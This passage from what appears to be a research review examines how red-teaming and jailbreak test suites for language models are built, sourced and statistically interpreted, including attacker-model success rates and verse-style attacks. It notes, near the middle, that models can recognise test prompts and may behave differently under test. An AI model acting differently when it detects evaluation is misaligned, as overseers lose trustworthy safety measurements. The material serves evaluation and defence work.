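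All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside the field. Nineteen studied only single messages, so their datasets could not include a tone that develops over a conversation, such as growing impatience or trust.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) found related problems in interviews with 17 practitioners in China. Organisations often lacked methods for testing from the user's point of view, and subtle risks to vulnerable users sometimes went unnoticed until after release. The practitioners were a narrow group. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. Neither set of interviews can show how common these practices are, but both explain how a team can unintentionally leave out a style.

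Developers of ordinary AI applications seem to work even less formally. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners, who described collecting test cases as colleagues and early users ran into problems. The practitioners sorted the cases by difficulty, or separated off-topic requests from sensitive ones. They did not describe sorting them by style.

### Combining people and machines

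It is natural to have a model propose many cases and people decide which ones matter. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used a language model to cover more risk categories and human writers for subtler or rarer cases. This plan is sensible, but the interview includes no measurement of how well it worked.

Lee and Kahng tested a more structured version with 16 people who were writing instructions for AI applications. Their system suggested inputs that might expose a weakness. When the application gave a wrong answer, the user explained why, and the system generated similar cases for the user to label. The system helped people build larger and richer test sets and write more specific instructions than a baseline tool did. The explanations are the main human contribution, because they show the system which difference between two inputs matters.

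The study was small and concerned application rules rather than attacks, and a richer test set doesn't necessarily contain more tones or dialects. GPT-Red combines people and models in a different way, and Wallace and colleagues found that a few examples or some general guidance could steer its attacks. So far, the evidence that mixed designs help with speed, volume and control is better than the evidence that they add variety of style. To measure variety, a study would need equal numbers of prompts from people alone, a model alone and the two together. It would also need to limit the number of prompts per person and have raters label the style without knowing the source.

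## Comparing a suite with real inputs, and what a clean result shows

A suite can include dozens of styles and still look nothing like what real users and attackers send. Testers can check this by comparing the suite with a reference sample, such as a log of real conversations. The choice of sample matters at least as much as the choice of measure, and no good public sample of real attacks exists.

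### Measuring the difference

The simplest comparison uses average similarity. The tester computes an embedding of every prompt, then finds the average similarity for three kinds of pairs: two prompts from the suite, two from the reference sample, and one from each. If both collections came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines them into one distance. Its square is

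average within the suite + average within the reference sample − 2 × average between the two

For example, averages of 0.20, 0.06 and 0.05 give 0.20 + 0.06 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.16. Two samples from the same source would score close to zero. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to match those in the other.

A tester can also train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and then test it on prompts it has not seen. With equal numbers from each collection, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier is guessing, and 100% means it can always tell them apart. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) used this test on simulated customers in a telecom company's support chat. One simulator was a small Qwen2.5 model trained on real chats. Sixteen volunteers rated its conversations almost as realistic as genuine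 ones, but a classifier sorted 97.7% of whole conversations correctly. The classifier's accuracy fell to 77.9% when it judged one customer message at a time, partly because the simulator then wrote only the customer's side rather than both sides. People who find a suite realistic may therefore miss differences that a classifier detects easily.

The same test can help separate style from content. Veyret and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini translate everything into polite English before running a simpler, word-based classifier on it, and accuracy fell by only about 0.02 on average. Most of the differences the classifier used were apparently in what the simulated customers said, unless the translation left traces of its own. Topic is a bigger problem for a red-teaming suite. A classifier can easily separate questions about fraud from questions about holidays, so near-perfect accuracy on such a comparison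 doesn't show that the suite's wording is unrealistic. The tester should compare prompts on similar subjects.

The model under test may also distinguish test prompts from real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify recorded interactions as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the interactions from each group of existing tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Formats such as exam-style questions often made the tests recognizable. The tests covered alignment, coding and question answering, and did not include jailbreak suites. But a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so unrealistic prompts can bias a result as well as narrow its scope.

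A suite that passes all these comparisons can still have too few prompts in rare styles. Pal and colleagues point out that a test for a shift between two distributions can correctly detect no shift even when rare cases are poorly covered.

### AdvBench and HarmBench against ordinary chat

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by words and phrases, with more weight on rare ones, and by embeddings. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and chat messages.

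The threefold gap between the two averages is good evidence that the benchmark prompts are not a random sample of ordinary chat, since the averages would match if they were. But Kaur does not report the average similarity within the chat sample. Ordinary messages cover so many subjects that two of them might be no more alike than a chat message and an AdvBench prompt. The low similarity between the collections therefore doesn't show that an individual benchmark prompt looks odd. AdvBench's many near-duplicates also raise the benchmarks' average similarity, and neither representation separates style from topic.

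Kaur also calculated Wasserstein distances and MMD. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the chat messages (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together don't approximate real use, which follows from these results. Kaur also concludes that they sample a narrow and partly redundant region, but that fits less well with the distance between them.

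Kaur acknowledges a more basic limit of the comparison, which is that LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use and so can't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary chat and close to what attackers write, as its designers would want. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Without one, nobody can properly test Golchin and Wetter's claim that real attackers rarely use overt triggering cues.

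### Records of real attacks

All the available substitutes leave out some attackers. Researchers who collect jailbreaks from online communities see only posts that outsiders can read. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Prompts from one Discord community took 142 days to reach Reddit, and some prompt writers there asked others not to share their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Public collections therefore get the most closely guarded prompts late or not at all.

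Websites that publish jailbreaks add a second filter. JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, vetted submissions and let users vote on them, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). It listed the most popular prompts first. Because it collected reusable templates that work with many requests, it is a poor record of people who ask once, in their own words. A prompt's popularity doesn't guarantee that it works. In *PrompTrend* (2025), prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%.

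*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) introduced the largest public collection, JailbreakDB, which has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. This collection has a different bias, because its prompts come from datasets released with research on attacks and defences. A suite that closely resembles JailbreakDB may only resemble other researchers' suites.

Chat logs record what people sent, including failed attempts that nobody would post. The best-known public log, *WildChat* (2024), came from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this arrangement may encourage sensitive or forbidden uses. Many of WildChat's jailbreak prompts are exact copies of ones that circulated online, so a few popular templates can take up much of a sample. ShareGPT, another log, contains conversations that users chose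 to publish. *ToxicChat* (2023) took prompts from a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, aiming for about 10,000 and keeping the natural proportion of toxic ones. It labelled jailbreak attempts separately and covers only the first message of each conversation.

Publishers also remove material. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the public version of a larger edition of WildChat has 3.20 million conversations and leaves out 1.54 million toxic ones. The removed conversations, about a third of the original, are presumably the ones a red team would most want to see.

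Picking attacks out of a log can distort the range of tone in the sample. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations and counted a jailbreak as successful when a toxicity score exceeded 0.5 for both the user and the model. A courteous or scholarly request could easily score too low to be counted. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) describes a test set with a similar bias, made of the 200 WildChat conversations in each category whose last user message had the highest moderation score. Treating everything from a hostile setting as an attack would not work either. In a sample of DEF CON and ShareGPT conversations read for the pooled study, most were not jailbreak attempts.

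Companies can observe real misuse directly, but they publish very little of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, selected because they had enough detail to classify the techniques involved. By comparison, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, though for violations of every kind (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

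Both misuse reports depend on detection, so they omit attackers whose wording never raised suspicion. They also describe what attackers did, such as writing malware, much more than how they phrased their requests. This makes the reports useful for choosing harm categories and contexts, but of little help with tone or grammar.

### Fidelity in *Jailbreak-Zero*

The fidelity score in *Jailbreak-Zero* also depends on a reference sample. Hu and colleagues divide the perplexity of real prompts by that of generated ones, and the real prompts come from ShareGPT. A high score therefore means that the generated prompts are about as predictable as conversations people chose to share, not that they resemble attacks. The score also captures much less than a classifier does, because it compares only average predictability, and two collections can be equally predictable but still easy to tell apart.

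Their results show that making prompts more realistic can have drawbacks. Their basic attacker scored 0.475, so its prompts had roughly twice the perplexity of real ones. The table shows the effects of steering it toward user-like wording or new topics. Diversity is the average number of topics per policy. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024.

| Version of the attacker | Fidelity | Diversity | ASR |
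|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.475 | 196 | 21.1% |
| Steered toward user-like wording | 0.498 | 176 | 12.6% |
| Steered toward new topics | 0.474 | 225 | 16.3% |
| Trained for success only | 0.433 | 182 | 56.2% |
| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 0.506 | 321 | 48.4% |

Steering improved one quality but worsened others. The attacker in the last row beat the basic one on all three measures, though, so the trade-off is partly a limitation of the method. The diversity measure counts only successful prompts, so a version with few successes has fewer prompts in which to find topics. This probably accounts for some of the differences.

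The "coverage" that Hu and colleagues measure also depends on which model they attack. In these experiments, they count a policy as covered if more than 10% of the prompts succeed. The same English prompts covered 64.3% of the 14 policies against Llama 3.1 8B but 78.6% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

### One model, three failure rates

Good coverage and a representative sample are different aims, and they can lead to very different failure rates for the same model. Suppose that neutral prompts make up 95% of the traffic and get harmful answers 1% of the time, while verse makes up the other 5% and gets them 40% of the time. Weighted by traffic, the failure rate is

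0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

If attacks succeed 1% of the time with neutral prompts and 40% of the time with verse, a suite split evenly between the two would have an average success rate of 20.5%. An attacker who can choose the style will choose verse and succeed 40% of the time.

| Claim | Figure needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How often the product gives harmful answers in use | Rate weighted by each style's share of traffic | 2.95% |
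| How often an attacker who knows the weakest style succeeds | Highest rate for any style | 40% |
| Whether a new version does better than the old one on this suite | Average over the suite | 20.5% |

The last figure depends on how many prompts of each style the author happened to include, so it has little meaning outside the suite.

An evenly split suite can supply all three figures if its authors publish the results for each style. With 260 neutral prompts and 260 in verse, a tester can reweight the results to estimate the traffic rate with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. A random sample of 520 messages from the traffic would give a slightly larger standard error of 0.7 points. It would also contain only about 26 prompts in verse, so the standard error for the rate in verse would be almost ten points, compared with three for the split suite.

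Reweighting assumes that the verse in the suite resembles the verse users send and that the traffic shares are right. If verse made up 10% of the traffic instead of 5%, the weighted rate would be 4.9%.

Williams and colleagues provide evidence that representative prompts matter for the first claim. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to predict how often they would occur after release. They compared these predictions with ones based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real messages selected because models had handled them badly. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the representative conversations were right about the direction of the change 92% of the time. Those from the Challenging Prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better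 than chance.

The method is less reliable for exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change, and its forecast for one misbehaviour was 21 times too low. Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, but estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

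Representative samples are also bad at finding rare failures. For example, Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward, as the evenly split suite does for verse.

### What zero failures prove

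Suppose a suite produces no harmful answers at all. The true failure rate might still be above zero, and the 95% upper bound after n independent prompts is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, it is 0.57%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. For 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the suite. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of Golchin and Wetter's 207 AdvBench requests, which put its failure rate on that kind of request below 1.4%, but it answered nearly all of the disguised versions. OpenAI similarly warns in the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

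Kaur argues that clean results are still informative, and calculates how informative. If a tester is deciding whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts when the true rate is 1%, but 2,995 when it is 0.1%.

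A suite large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% can be much too small to show that a new model is safer than the last. Kaur estimates that about 3,700 prompts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, while AdvBench has a 23% chance.

The value of a clean result also depends on whether the suite would have caught an unsafe model. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models instead, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, although the success rate against unsafe models is the same. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the test on a model known to have the problem. For a suite of styles, it makes sense to run a separate control for each style.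 If the prompts in verse get no harmful answers even from a model with a known weakness for verse, a clean result in verse is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Rewrites of one request

These calculations assume independent prompts, and paired rewrites are not independent. A model that refuses a request in a fearful tone will probably refuse it in a polite one too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

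1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means that one version's result is no help in predicting another's, and 1 means that all versions of a request get the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a suite has 100 requests, each written in 11 tones, and the correlation between results for the same request is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so the 1,100 prompts give about as much information as 183 independent ones. If none of them gets a harmful answer, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 1.6%, rather than the 0.27% that 1,100 independent prompts would give. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula for independent prompts is only an approximation, and prefers a statistical model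 that includes the correlation directly.

A tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because if every answer is safe, there is no variation to correlate. The tester has to use a value from a model that does fail. The HarmBench averages that Panda and Rai published, about 7.4% for a single tone and 36.1% for any of 11, would fit a correlation of roughly 0.2, which would make the 1,100 prompts equivalent to about 370 independent ones. This estimate is crude because it pools 16 very different models.

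Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts with harmful results is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

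Correlation between paired rewrites makes comparisons between tones more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, comparing two tones on the same 100 requests is as precise as comparing them on 200 separate requests each. The correlation doesn't affect the result for any single tone, since each tone is still tested on 100 different requests. A clean result in one tone gives an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. To claim with the same confidence that all 11 tones are below some rate, the tester has to allow for 11 chances of being wrong, which raises the bound to about 5.3%. The higher bound is the relevant one if an attacker can pick the tone.

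### What to report about a suite

Developers already have most of the numbers that readers need for these calculations, but they seldom publish them. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, and none that gave the correlation between them. A report on a suite should state:

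- **Dimensions:** the styles, tones and contexts the authors meant to vary, with the full list of categories for each and the rules for telling them apart.
- **Counts per style:** the number of harmful and harmless prompts, and the number of different requests behind them, so that 1,100 rewrites of 100 requests don't pass for 1,100 independent tests.
- **Results per style:** harmful answers and refusals as whole numbers, the number of tries per prompt, the judge's error rates in that style, and the result for a model known to fail.
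- **Source of the prompts:** who or what wrote them, which model they were meant to defeat, and whether anyone removed the unsuccessful ones.
- **Distance to each reference sample:** the measure, the date of the sample, and the average similarity within the suite and within the sample as well as between them.

A suite's distances from ordinary chat, posted jailbreaks and any private record of misuse should stay separate, because an average would hide which kind of user the suite resembles. A suite of plain commands may be far from all three, while a suite of popular jailbreak templates will be close to the posted jailbreaks and far from ordinary chat.
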